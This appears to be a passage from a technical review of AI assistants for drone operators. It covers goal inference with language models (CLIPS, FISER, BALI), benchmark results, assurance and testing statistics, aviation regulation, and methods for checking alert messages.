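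The rules don't fully control the content either. When a model cuts a text by 93%, it chooses what to leave out, and the prompt doesn't specify which facts matter. A shortened flight report might omit the sentence about the rotor. When the researchers asked for even shorter versions of the most detailed explanations, the average length fell by about half and the similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

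Faithful wording also can't correct a questionable rule. The system counts a run as typical only if its duration, number of inspections and number of doubts all fall within their usual ranges, and each range covers roughly two-thirds of the runs. A run that falls outside any one range is "atypical", so atypical runs could outnumber typical ones.

Each explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to produce on a desktop computer with one graphics card. That is fast enough for a report after a flight but far too slow for the 17-second scenes in Das and colleagues' experiment. A bare fact such as "drone 3, battery low" also gains little from rephrasing. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but much of the wording can be written before the flight. Hsu and colleagues' assistant already takes its phrases from a list that a language model wrote in advance.

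The drone planner could use such a list as its lexicon. A language model would write, say, ten phrasings for each of the 24 readings. Operators would then say which reading each phrase refers to, and engineers would keep the short phrases that people reliably understand. At ten seconds per judgement, 240 phrases would take each operator 40 minutes. Real listeners would re-rank the phrases, as they did for the best Wavelength clues, and the planner would have each phrase's speaking time. For a fault that isn't on the list, such as the fishing line, the assistant could use a fixed phrase such as "Drone 3, unknown problem, check camera".

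## Can a language model interpret instructions inside an explicit model of goals?

An operator who hears "Drone 3, unknown problem, check camera" may answer "send the other one over for a look". Three other drones are available, so the instruction is ambiguous. A colleague who knew the operator's goal could probably work out which drone the operator meant.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe CLIPS, a hybrid that explicitly models a person pursuing a goal and uses a language model only at the point where plans turn into words. They tested it mainly in a gridworld, a map of squares, where a person wants one of four coloured gems. Many of the gems are behind coloured doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and is then used up. A robot can fetch keys and open doors for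 the person, but it can't pick up gems.

### From a goal to a sentence and back

CLIPS assumes that a request comes about in five steps:

1. The person has a goal from a fixed list. Before any evidence arrives, every goal is equally likely.
2. The person works out a joint plan, which covers both their own moves and the robot's.
3. The person follows the plan, usually choosing moves that lead cheaply to the goal but sometimes choosing worse ones.
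4. If the person speaks, they mention a few important actions from the plan, such as handing over a key. The program writes these as a command in formal notation.
5. A language model estimates how likely someone is to express that command in the words the robot heard.

The robot then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule. In simplified form, for each goal g with plan π,

$$P(g \mid u, a) \propto P(g) \times \sum_c P(u \mid c)\,P(c \mid \pi) \times \prod_t P(a_t \mid \pi)$$

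where u is the sentence, c a possible command and a the person's actions so far. The language model supplies only P(u | c). Nobody asks it what the person wants. It rates how natural the words would be for a command such as "hand over a key that is red", so it does the job of a lexicon but can handle any sentence.

This use of a language model as a likelihood function comes from an earlier version of the model. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to help an outside observer guess the shared goal of a person and a robot. Before either had moved, one instruction raised the model's average probability for the right gem from 0.25 to 0.64, and human observers' from 0.23 to 0.51. Across 20 scenes, the model's guesses had a correlation of 0.96 with people's.

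### "Pass me the red key"

Suppose a person wants either the yellow gem or the blue one. The yellow gem is on the left, behind a red door. The blue gem is on the right, behind a red door and a green door. Each side of the map has a red key. The person walks a few squares to the left and says "Pass me the red key." All the probabilities and costs below are invented.

The walk to the left has a probability of 0.6 if the person wants the yellow gem and 0.2 if they want the blue one. On its own, this evidence gives the yellow gem a probability of 0.75.

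For the yellow gem, the only thing to ask for is a red key. The language model gives the sentence a probability of 0.02 for that command, which is low because people could word the request in many other ways. For the blue gem, the person needs a red key and a green one, so they might ask for the red, the green or both. If these commands are equally likely, and the language model gives the sentence 0.02, 0 and 0.001 respectively, the average is 0.007. The request therefore also favours the yellow gem, although both plans need a red key. Together,

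$$P(\text{yellow}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.007} \approx 0.90$$

The robot still has to choose a key. It picks the action with the lowest expected cost, where cost is roughly the effort remaining until the person has their gem.

| Robot fetches | Cost if yellow | Cost if blue | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left key | 6 | 14 | 6.8 |
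| Right key | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |

The robot fetches the left key. But if using that key put the blue gem almost out of reach, raising the gem's cost from 14 to 60, the left key's expected cost would rise to 11.6. The robot would then fetch the right key, even though it assigns a 90% probability to the person wanting the yellow gem.

In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test scenes, a person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS computes that the blue gem is more likely than the green one to be the person's goal, but it opens the door that leads to both. A version that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and plans only for that goal opens the riskier door 66% of the time.

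### Why the robot ignores its own moves

The joint plan also predicts the robot's actions, so an outside observer, as in the 2023 model, can treat those actions as further evidence about the person's goal. The robot itself should not, because its actions come from its own guess about the goal rather than from the person's actual goal.

Suppose the robot stands still for three steps while it gathers evidence. Under the joint plan, it would stand still at each step with probability 0.1 if the person needed help and 0.9 if they didn't. If the robot counted its own stillness as evidence, it would multiply the odds that the person doesn't need help by nine at each step, or by 729 over the three steps, and waiting alone would lead it to decide against helping.

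CLIPS avoids this by treating the robot's actions as interventions, which can change the state of the world but are not evidence of the person's goal. The equation above therefore includes only the person's actions. In a control room, an assistant could make the same mistake by staying quiet about drone 3 and then taking its own silence as a sign that drone 3 doesn't matter to the operator.

### How well it works

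Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the gridworld and 25 for a simulated household, where the person might be laying a table or gathering ingredients. They also had 100 people each judge 15 of the gridworld problems. In the table, precision is the share of an assistant's chosen actions that were the right way to help.

| Method | Probability of the true gem | Precision, gridworld | Precision, household |
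|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| CLIPS without the person's actions | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| CLIPS without the person's words | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Literal reading of the words, no goals | – | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

The literal reader also uses a language model, and the table shows the better of two versions in the gridworld, so comparing it with CLIPS is a good test of what the explicit model of goals adds. In the gridworld, reasoning about goals raised precision from 0.65 to 0.90 even without watching the person. In the household, reasoning about goals from the words alone was no better than reading them literally. There the assistant had to see, for instance, that the person had put out three plates to know how many forks to bring.

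CLIPS didn't become certain which gem was the goal because some scenes are ambiguous. It also did better than the average rater, but the test favored it. The person in each scene plans much as CLIPS assumes, and the puzzle was unfamiliar to the raters.

In one gridworld scene the person took an inefficient route, and CLIPS confidently gave the wrong help. Ying and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in the earlier version, which could go wrong if the person stood still for a few extra steps. An operator who pauses briefly could cause the same problem. In the main tests, the robot stopped updating its estimate once the person had spoken. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it keep updating, gridworld precision rose to 1.00, and precision without the person's words rose from 0.43 to 0.88. Continuing to watch the person seems to be an easy way to protect against a wrong first guess.

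CLIPS can also do more than the person asked. In another scene, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and the robot fetches both. That is helpful with keys, but an operator who asked for one drone may not want two to take off.

GPT-4V's result is dated, since the researchers tested a preview from late 2023. They showed it a picture of the map, whereas CLIPS received an exact symbolic description. GPT-4V invented labels and misjudged which gems were behind which doors. Its 0.29 for the true gem is barely better than picking one of the four at random, but this is weak evidence of how well a language model can reason about goals once it knows what is on the map.

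### Newer models in the same gridworld

In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) removed most of the perception problem by giving language models the map as text. Their Instruction Inference task has 20 scenes adapted from the same gridworld, and 52 people also took part.

| | Right gem, basic prompt | Right gem, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 80% |
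| Gemma-3-27B | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | – |

The basic prompt gave the models roughly what the people had, including two worked scenes. The fuller one had seven examples with step-by-step reasoning and some extra rules, such as a reminder to infer which gem the person wanted. With the fuller prompt and no explicit model of goals, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. This fits Bila and colleagues' finding that their models filled in missing details well when the natural guess was right. There were only 20 scenes, though, so the gap between 85% and 80% is a single scene.

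Some of the remaining errors were planning errors. In one scene, where the person needed two red keys, DeepSeek-R1 fetched the nearer one, and its output wrongly stated that walls blocked the way to the other. A search program with a correct map would have found the route.

The models were also poor at distinguishing unclear instructions from clear ones. The published scores imply that GPT-4o, with the basic prompt, labelled all 20 instructions unclear, although eight were clear. With the fuller prompt, it still mislabelled five of those eight. An assistant that asked for clarification based on these labels would often interrupt operators who had given clear instructions.

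### When the person's habits are the missing fact

Language models do less well on a harder test, *HandMeThat* (2023), a text-based household benchmark in which a simulated person does some chores and then asks a robot for something. The requests come in four levels, and those at level 1 are unambiguous. At level 2 the robot has to infer the goal from what the person has been doing. At level 3 it also has to consider what else the person could have said. For example, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" probably refers to a book if there are books all over the room, because someone who wanted the only coat wouldn't need to mention the sofa. At level 4 several objects would serve the goal equally well, and the right one depends only on the person's preferences.

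In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed FISER, a method in which a model states what the person wants before planning the robot's actions. They tested it by prompting GPT-4 Turbo and by training a tiny network of about five million parameters. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) repeated the prompted version with newer models, including GPT-5, on 400 episodes. The table shows success rates with FISER alongside those of people.

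| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo | Small trained network | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 89% | 81% |
| 2 | 80% | 36% | 74% | 18% |
| 3 | 40% | 18% | 52% | 8% |
| 4 | 30% | 17% | 43% | 7% |

In CEMIR, Hosseynzadeh and colleagues' alternative, one model writes a short description of each of the person's actions and another draws a picture of it. GPT-5 then receives both along with the original text. CEMIR made no reliable difference for any of the four models at any level. That isn't surprising, since the pictures came from the text and so contained no new facts about the person.

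Surprisingly, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on levels 2 to 4. The two studies used different samples of episodes and scored them differently, but the difference in prompts may matter most. Wan and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo what kinds of goal the simulated person could have, while GPT-5 got two solved episodes picked at random. Even with more help, GPT-4 Turbo once fetched a radish for someone making soup because radishes go in some soups, though none of the simulated person's recipes included them.

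The small network beat people on levels 3 and 4, probably because it had learned the simulated person's habits from its training data rather than because it understands requests better than people do. Success on this benchmark therefore depends heavily on knowing what this person tends to want. CLIPS has that knowledge in a hand-written list, the small network learned it from examples, and GPT-5 mostly had to guess. A stronger model may guess better, but it can't deduce a crew's habits from general knowledge.

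Stating the intention first raised the small network's success at level 2 from 55% to 74%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 25% to 36%. But to train the network this way, Wan and colleagues needed the correct intention for every training episode. A simulator provides this automatically, but in a control room someone would have to label it.

### What people still write by hand

The language model in CLIPS saves engineers from writing a lexicon, but they still have to write nearly everything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues listed the possible goals (four gems in the gridworld and six or twelve tasks per household scenario) and described the rules of each world in a planning language. They also chose which actions a person would think worth mentioning and wrote four versions of how the person might weigh their own effort against the robot's. The language model needed 18 example pairs of commands and sentences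 for the gridworld and 12 for the household. General-purpose search was unreliable in the household, so they derived a formula for the remaining work by hand.

The researchers used base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, because these spread their probabilities more widely and are less prone to overconfidence. OpenAI withdrew curie, the model used for the gridworld results, in January 2024, so nobody can now reproduce them exactly. A control room would do better with a model it can keep on its own computers.

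The larger obstacle is that CLIPS works through every goal and every command that fits the plan. This is easy with four gems, but if an operator could send each of four drones to any of ten areas, there would be 10,000 goals, each needing its own plan. The number of commands also grows with the length of the plan. A plan with three actions worth mentioning gives seven possible commands, while one with 20 gives 1,350 even if no command mentions more than three actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest sampling only the more likely possibilities, with a language model proposing the commands.

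Other researchers have used language models to write more of the explicit model. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model sets the parameters of the model of the person from a description of the situation. *AutoToM* (2025) goes further and starts without a fixed list of what a person might want or believe. It proposes a model, draws conclusions from it and uses them to revise the model. As in SAGE, language models fill in the parts of an older theory, and the risk is similar because a goal that the language model fails to propose gets zero probability.

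Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested goal inference without a predefined list of goals. In their system, BALI, a robot helps someone cook after hearing only a preference such as "something sweet and healthy". A language model keeps a list of dishes the person might be making, and a planner looks a few steps ahead. BALI can also ask a question when its uncertainty outweighs a penalty for interrupting, which rises just after each question and then falls.

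Across 967 simulated meals of about 23 steps each, a small language model working alone took 13.1 unnecessary steps per meal. BALI took 4.9 without asking any questions. Its first guess at the dish was right 57.5% of the time, hardly better than the language model's 56.4%, but its three best guesses included the right dish 98% of the time, compared with 87%. Its planner also favours actions that suit several likely dishes, so much of the gain seems to come from acting sensibly while unsure of the dish. Asking questions, about two per meal, reduced the unnecessary steps to 4.1, or 3.1 with a larger model.

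Hand-written knowledge still helped a lot. Providing the full list of 30 recipes cut unnecessary steps from 13.1 to 6.2 for the language model alone, and from 4.9 to 1.9 for BALI. Adding a bank of many ways to make each dish cut BALI's unnecessary steps to 0.1. Nobody could write such a bank for a kitchen with unlimited recipes, but a drone crew has a limited set of missions, and its operating procedures may already include many of them.

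### Do stronger models make the explicit part unnecessary?

A direct test would give a language model the same goals, rules and observations as an explicit method. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, using observed actions but no instructions. Each problem had an average of about 14 candidate goals. The explicit method identifies each goal's landmarks, the actions that every route to it must include, and picks the goal with the largest share already done.

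| | Right goal, half the actions seen | Right goal, all seen | Seconds per problem, half seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 69% | 99% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 97% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 79% | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 45% | 10 |

An answer counted as right if the true goal was among those tied for first place, which favours methods that give several goals. With half the actions visible, GPT-OSS-20B's answers included 2.7 goals on average and the landmark method's included 1.1. On a stricter measure that penalises extra guesses, the landmark method scored 64% with half the actions visible, compared with 54% for GPT-OSS-20B. Once all the actions were visible, GPT-OSS-20B scored higher, at 94% to the landmark method's 89%.

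A fairly small open-weight model can therefore come close to the explicit calculation, though far more slowly. GPT-5.4 did worse than that smaller model, so general capability doesn't reliably predict this skill. The prompt may partly explain the result, because it asked for the scores before the explanation, and a model that answered immediately couldn't have worked through the evidence first. GPT-4o hardly improved as it received more actions, which is a serious fault in an assistant that is supposed to revise its estimate of what an operator wants.

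Stronger models will probably do more of the listing of goals and interpreting of words, and with good examples they may also infer simple goals about as well as people do. The calculation of expected loss is most worth keeping explicit. When the operator says "send the other one over", a language model may be 90% sure that this means drone 2. Whether to send drone 2 at once still depends on what would happen if the model is wrong. If drone 2 is the only one watching a trapped crew, the assistant should ask first.

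## What can be checked before lives depend on the system?

An assistant that sends drone 2 away from a trapped crew can't undo the decision, so developers need evidence of how it behaves, which engineers call assurance, before anyone relies on it. For an assistant that sends alerts, this evidence should show that the messages are true and arrive while the operator can still act, that the operator understands them as intended, and that the number arriving in a given time is limited.

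A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. An exhaustive test runs every case on a finite list, while a sample covers only some cases, so the tester has to estimate the results for the rest. The table shows the strongest evidence a developer could realistically get for each kind of system.

| System | True | In time | Understood | Limited in number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built planner with a fixed lexicon | Proved | Tested exhaustively on a limited set of scenes | Sampled | Proved |
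| Neural model that writes freely | Sampled | Sampled | Sampled | Sampled |
| Rules that send neural phrases people have reviewed | Proved | Tested exhaustively on a limited set of scenes | Sampled | Proved |
| Neural model that picks from a reviewed list | Proved, if code blocks false choices | Sampled | Sampled | Proved, if code counts messages |
| Rules that pick the facts or the message, with a language model writing or judging live | Sampled | Sampled, or proved with a deadline and a fixed alarm | Sampled | Proved |
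| Explicit model that acts on a language model's reading of the operator | Proved for fixed replies | Sampled | Sampled, in both directions | Proved |

Every result marked "proved" in the first column depends on the sensors being right. An engineer can prove that the assistant announces a low battery only when the reading is 15% or below, but that proof doesn't help if the gauge sticks at 60% while the battery drains. Whether teammates understand the messages depends on the people involved, so developers can only test it with a sample of people, whether the model is hand-built or neural.

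### What a finite list makes possible

The drone lexicon has 24 full sentences, six short messages and a beep. A reviewer can read the whole list in a few minutes and strike out anything confusing. Researchers can then try each message on operators, and a standard calculation tells them how many tries they need. If a message fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

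$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If 30 operators all understand "Drone 3 battery level is low", up to 10% of operators might still misunderstand it. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 trials per sentence without a failure. At ten seconds per trial, testing all 24 sentences would take 20 hours. Testing the short messages and the beep 300 times each, for each of the 24 readings an operator might be worried about, would take another 140 hours.

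A finite lexicon also allows an exhaustive test of the planner. If at most four of the 24 readings become critical during a seven-step scene, each at any step, and then stay critical, there are about 26 million possible scenes. Including the eight starting levels of awareness that Das and colleagues simulated raises the total to 210 million. At 0.02 seconds per plan, testing them all would take one processor 49 days, or 40 processors a little over a day. The test depends on the four-reading limit, because without it the number of scenes rises to about five billion trillion.

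Such a test can expose requirements that no assistant could meet. If three readings become critical at once, announcing each in a three-step sentence takes nine steps, but the scene has only seven. The designers would have to decide in advance which warning to shorten or drop.

But approving every message and running every scene still doesn't establish that the right message goes out at the right time. The exhaustive test scores each plan with the planner's own model of the operator. All 210 million runs will pass even though an operator who has been worrying about drone 3's battery all morning will misread "Battery". A clear message such as "Drone 3 battery level is low" also does harm if it delays a warning about a failed rotor. Some pilots did the opposite of what the collision-avoidance command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" required, even though it came from a short, official list.

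### What aviation regulators ask

In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested asking developers whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how they handle alerts, explanations and override, and how they will detect declining performance once the system is in use. It also suggested asking whether the expected human role is realistic when things go wrong, and warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". By that standard, Das and colleagues' experiment leaves a gap. Its briefings guaranteed that the planner was right about what participants had been told, so the experiment did not test what happens when the planner is wrong about this.

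The agency sorts AI by its relationship to the person. Level 0 works in the background with no link to decisions. Level 1 supports a person's information gathering or decisions, Level 2 makes decisions or acts under human oversight, and Level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention at the time. An assistant that only talks would probably count as Level 1. But if it omits a no-fly-zone warning because it has run out of speaking time, it has made a decision that the operator has no chance to review.

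A planner can fall under this framework even if it is built by hand. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes symbolic reasoning, expert systems, and search and optimisation methods under "logic- and knowledge-based" AI. The drone planner infers beliefs and searches through plans, so it seems to qualify.

EASA's rules for AI in aviation are unfinished. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI for later. That would exclude both the hand-built planner and a language model. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance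 to symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August.

The comment period on the November proposal closed in March. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Two months later, Corry (2026), in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*, described ED-324, an industry standard for certifying AI in aviation products, as still emerging. A developer in late 2026 can therefore work from drafts and good questions, but has no finished European rule for either approach.

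EASA considers a machine-learning model's behaviour inseparable from the data and training behind it, and suggests asking how developers selected and labelled the data. A drone company that rents another company's language model will struggle to answer that question. But EASA also says AI tools may not need their own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. This appears to favour using a language model to draft the lexicon before the flight, when people can check every phrase, over having it word alerts live.

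The European pilots' association considers "black box" systems unsuitable, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The first certified AI systems will probably do narrower jobs than an AI teammate. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first to warn pilots that their aircraft may overrun the runway, followed by systems that detect traffic.

Conventional alerts already have a certification standard, CS 25.1322, which ranks them as warnings, cautions or advisories and requires that crews can detect and understand them even when several sound at once. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) adds a task to bring the alerting systems of existing large aeroplanes up to this standard as far as possible. The planner has no such ranking, so the standard is a useful comparison even though it doesn't apply to a drone operator's console.

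### A warning from hospitals

Many US hospitals adopted a commercial alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before it had been independently tested. The alert uses a model that predicts sepsis from patient records. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

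Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who hadn't received antibiotics in time. An alert about someone already under treatment is correct, but it takes up attention and changes little, like telling a drone operator about a battery they are already watching. A test that counts only correct alerts would not show this problem, so developers also need to measure how much each alert adds to what the user already knows.

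### Putting limits on a language model

A template is the simplest limit. Ordinary code fills the gaps in a sentence such as "Drone _, _ low" from the sensor data, and the language model decides only which template to use and when. If the code copies the drone number and the fault from the same record, the assistant can't report one drone's fault as another's.

Constrained decoding leaves the model a little more freedom. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. A constrained decoder sets that probability to zero for any token that would break a written grammar. If the grammar permits four drones and six attributes, the output is always one of 24 sentences. This guarantees the form of the message but not its truth, since "Drone 4 battery low" is still grammatical when drone 3 has the problem. The voice-command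 model for drone swarms had only 13 actions to choose from and still got about three in ten commands wrong. For alerts, code could continually rebuild the grammar to permit only faults the sensors currently show. The model could still mention the wrong fault first, but it couldn't report one the sensors don't show.

When a system words its messages freely, their meaning needs to be checked. One method is to translate each message back into a formal statement and compare that statement with the facts. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (Argenziano, Umili and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models translate from ordinary language to formal statements and back, using a simulated vineyard where robots harvest grapes.

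Going from words to logic, their system turned instructions into temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, next or eventually. For example, one instruction forbids visiting line 1 without calling the support robot right afterwards, and also forbids calling the support robot without having visited line 1 right before. In temporal logic, this becomes

$$G(b \iff X a)$$

where b is the visit, a is the call, G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The system got 86% of navigation instructions right. On instructions that also involved actions and conditions, it got only 22% right at first. Adding examples to the prompt raised this to 77%, and examples covering more of the vineyard's vocabulary raised it to 88%. At that rate, about one instruction in eight produces a wrong formula, which the planner then carries out faithfully. GPT-3.5 had written the test sentences, and a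 tired operator might phrase things less neatly.

In the other direction, GPT-4o received the robot's plan and answered questions such as "What are you going to do next?" A second copy of GPT-4o turned each answer into a list of facts, which the researchers compared with the plan. Over 30 runs each, soundness, the share of stated facts that were true, averaged 0.99 for questions about the present, 0.96 for the past and 0.88 for the future. Completeness, the share of true facts that the answer stated, averaged 0.67, 0.80 and 0.58.

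Argenziano and colleagues conclude that the answers, especially those about the present and past, are almost free of invented facts. Omitting facts is often sensible, but they count an omitted rotor failure the same as an omitted location. An alarm needs to mention every urgent fact and can skip most of the others.

The measure also handles time badly. As printed, the formulas compare one list of facts with every past or future state and average the results. Suppose the robot will visit line 2 and then line 3. An accurate answer that mentions both places gets half marks for each state, because the robot is never in both at once. An answer that puts the visits in the wrong order gets the same score. The 0.88 for the future therefore doesn't reliably measure how often forecasts are wrong, and a check built this way wouldn't show whether an alert had the timing right.

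The second copy of GPT-4o could also share the first one's mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the first model's alerts are wrong and the checker misses 5% of wrong alerts. If the two fail independently, one alert in 2,000 is wrong and gets through. If the checker shares a fifth of the first model's mistakes, the figure rises to about one in 400. Ordinary code can check an alert about one drone and one fault without a language model. It can look for the drone's number and a short list of fault words, and reject anything it doesn't recognise.

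A fixed alarm is the obvious replacement for a rejected alert. Suppose the operator must start responding within ten seconds of a fault, and the alarm sentence takes three seconds to say. If the language model's message hasn't passed its check after seven seconds, the alarm has to start. With three faults at once, the alarm sentences take nine seconds, so the model gets only one second. The system that rephrased robot explanations took 10 to 20 seconds per text and would have missed both deadlines. A fixed alarm can also leave problems unannounced, as the one in Das and colleagues' experiment did with all the late problems. A better fall-back would announce the most urgent fault first.

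### The trial nobody has run

None of the experiments covered so far compares how many hazards the same trained operators miss with a hand-built assistant and with a language model. Argenziano and colleagues had seven expert farmers try their system in the simulator, but left a proper user study for later.

The missing trial would randomly assign licensed drone pilots to the fixed alarm, the hand-built planner, a current language model, or a hybrid with checks and a fall-back. All four assistants would receive the same sensor data, and their developers would freeze the software before the first session. The scenes should include long quiet stretches, a fault that isn't in the lexicon, a faulty sensor, and pilots who have forgotten the briefing or expect trouble on the wrong drone. Bansal and colleagues point out that partners also have to verify that they have understood each other, because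 stating something isn't enough to establish common ground. The trial should therefore record which reading each pilot checks after an alert.

The main outcomes should be missed hazards and the delay before the pilot responds correctly. Averaging the delay over only the handled hazards would be misleading. If pilots using one assistant handle 90 of 100 hazards in an average of six seconds, and pilots using another handle only the 70 easiest in an average of four seconds, the second assistant looks faster because its average leaves out the difficult hazards. Comparing the share of all hazards handled within one second, two seconds and so on avoids this problem.

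The number of hazards a trial needs depends on how common the failure is. People using the planner missed 14.2% of critical problems, so misses are frequent enough to compare directly. The trial needs about 1,000 independent hazards per assistant to have an 80% chance of telling a 14% miss rate from a 10% one. Results from the same pilot aren't independent, because some pilots are better than others. If each pilot faces 40 hazards and results from the same pilot have a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs roughly three times as many hazards, or 3,000 hazards and 76 pilots per assistant. At four hazards an hour, the whole trial would take about 3,000 hours in the simulator.

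Naming the wrong drone should be much rarer. If an assistant handled 3,000 independent alerts without doing it, the rule of three would put the rate below about one in 1,000. A fleet with 20 alerts a day could still have one such mistake every 50 days. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about one in 630. To show a rate below one in 10,000, each assistant would need to handle 30,000 alerts without this mistake, which would require 750 pilots at 40 alerts per pilot.

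Developers can do most of that work without pilots, by replaying recorded or simulated scenes and checking each message against the data. At two seconds per alert, 30,000 alerts take about 17 hours. Replays can test whether messages are true, when they arrive and how many there are, but not whether pilots understand them. The scenes also have to differ. Running one scene a thousand times shows how much a language model's output varies, but it counts as only one test of a planner that always gives the same answer to the same input.

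The count of clean alerts also restarts whenever the software changes. A company that replaces its language model every few months would need another 30,000 clean alerts each time, and new pilots if the wording had changed. An engineer who adjusts a battery threshold in the hand-built planner can rerun all 210 million scenes in about a day, but would still have to find out whether operators who are warned earlier bring the drone home or wait for a second warning.
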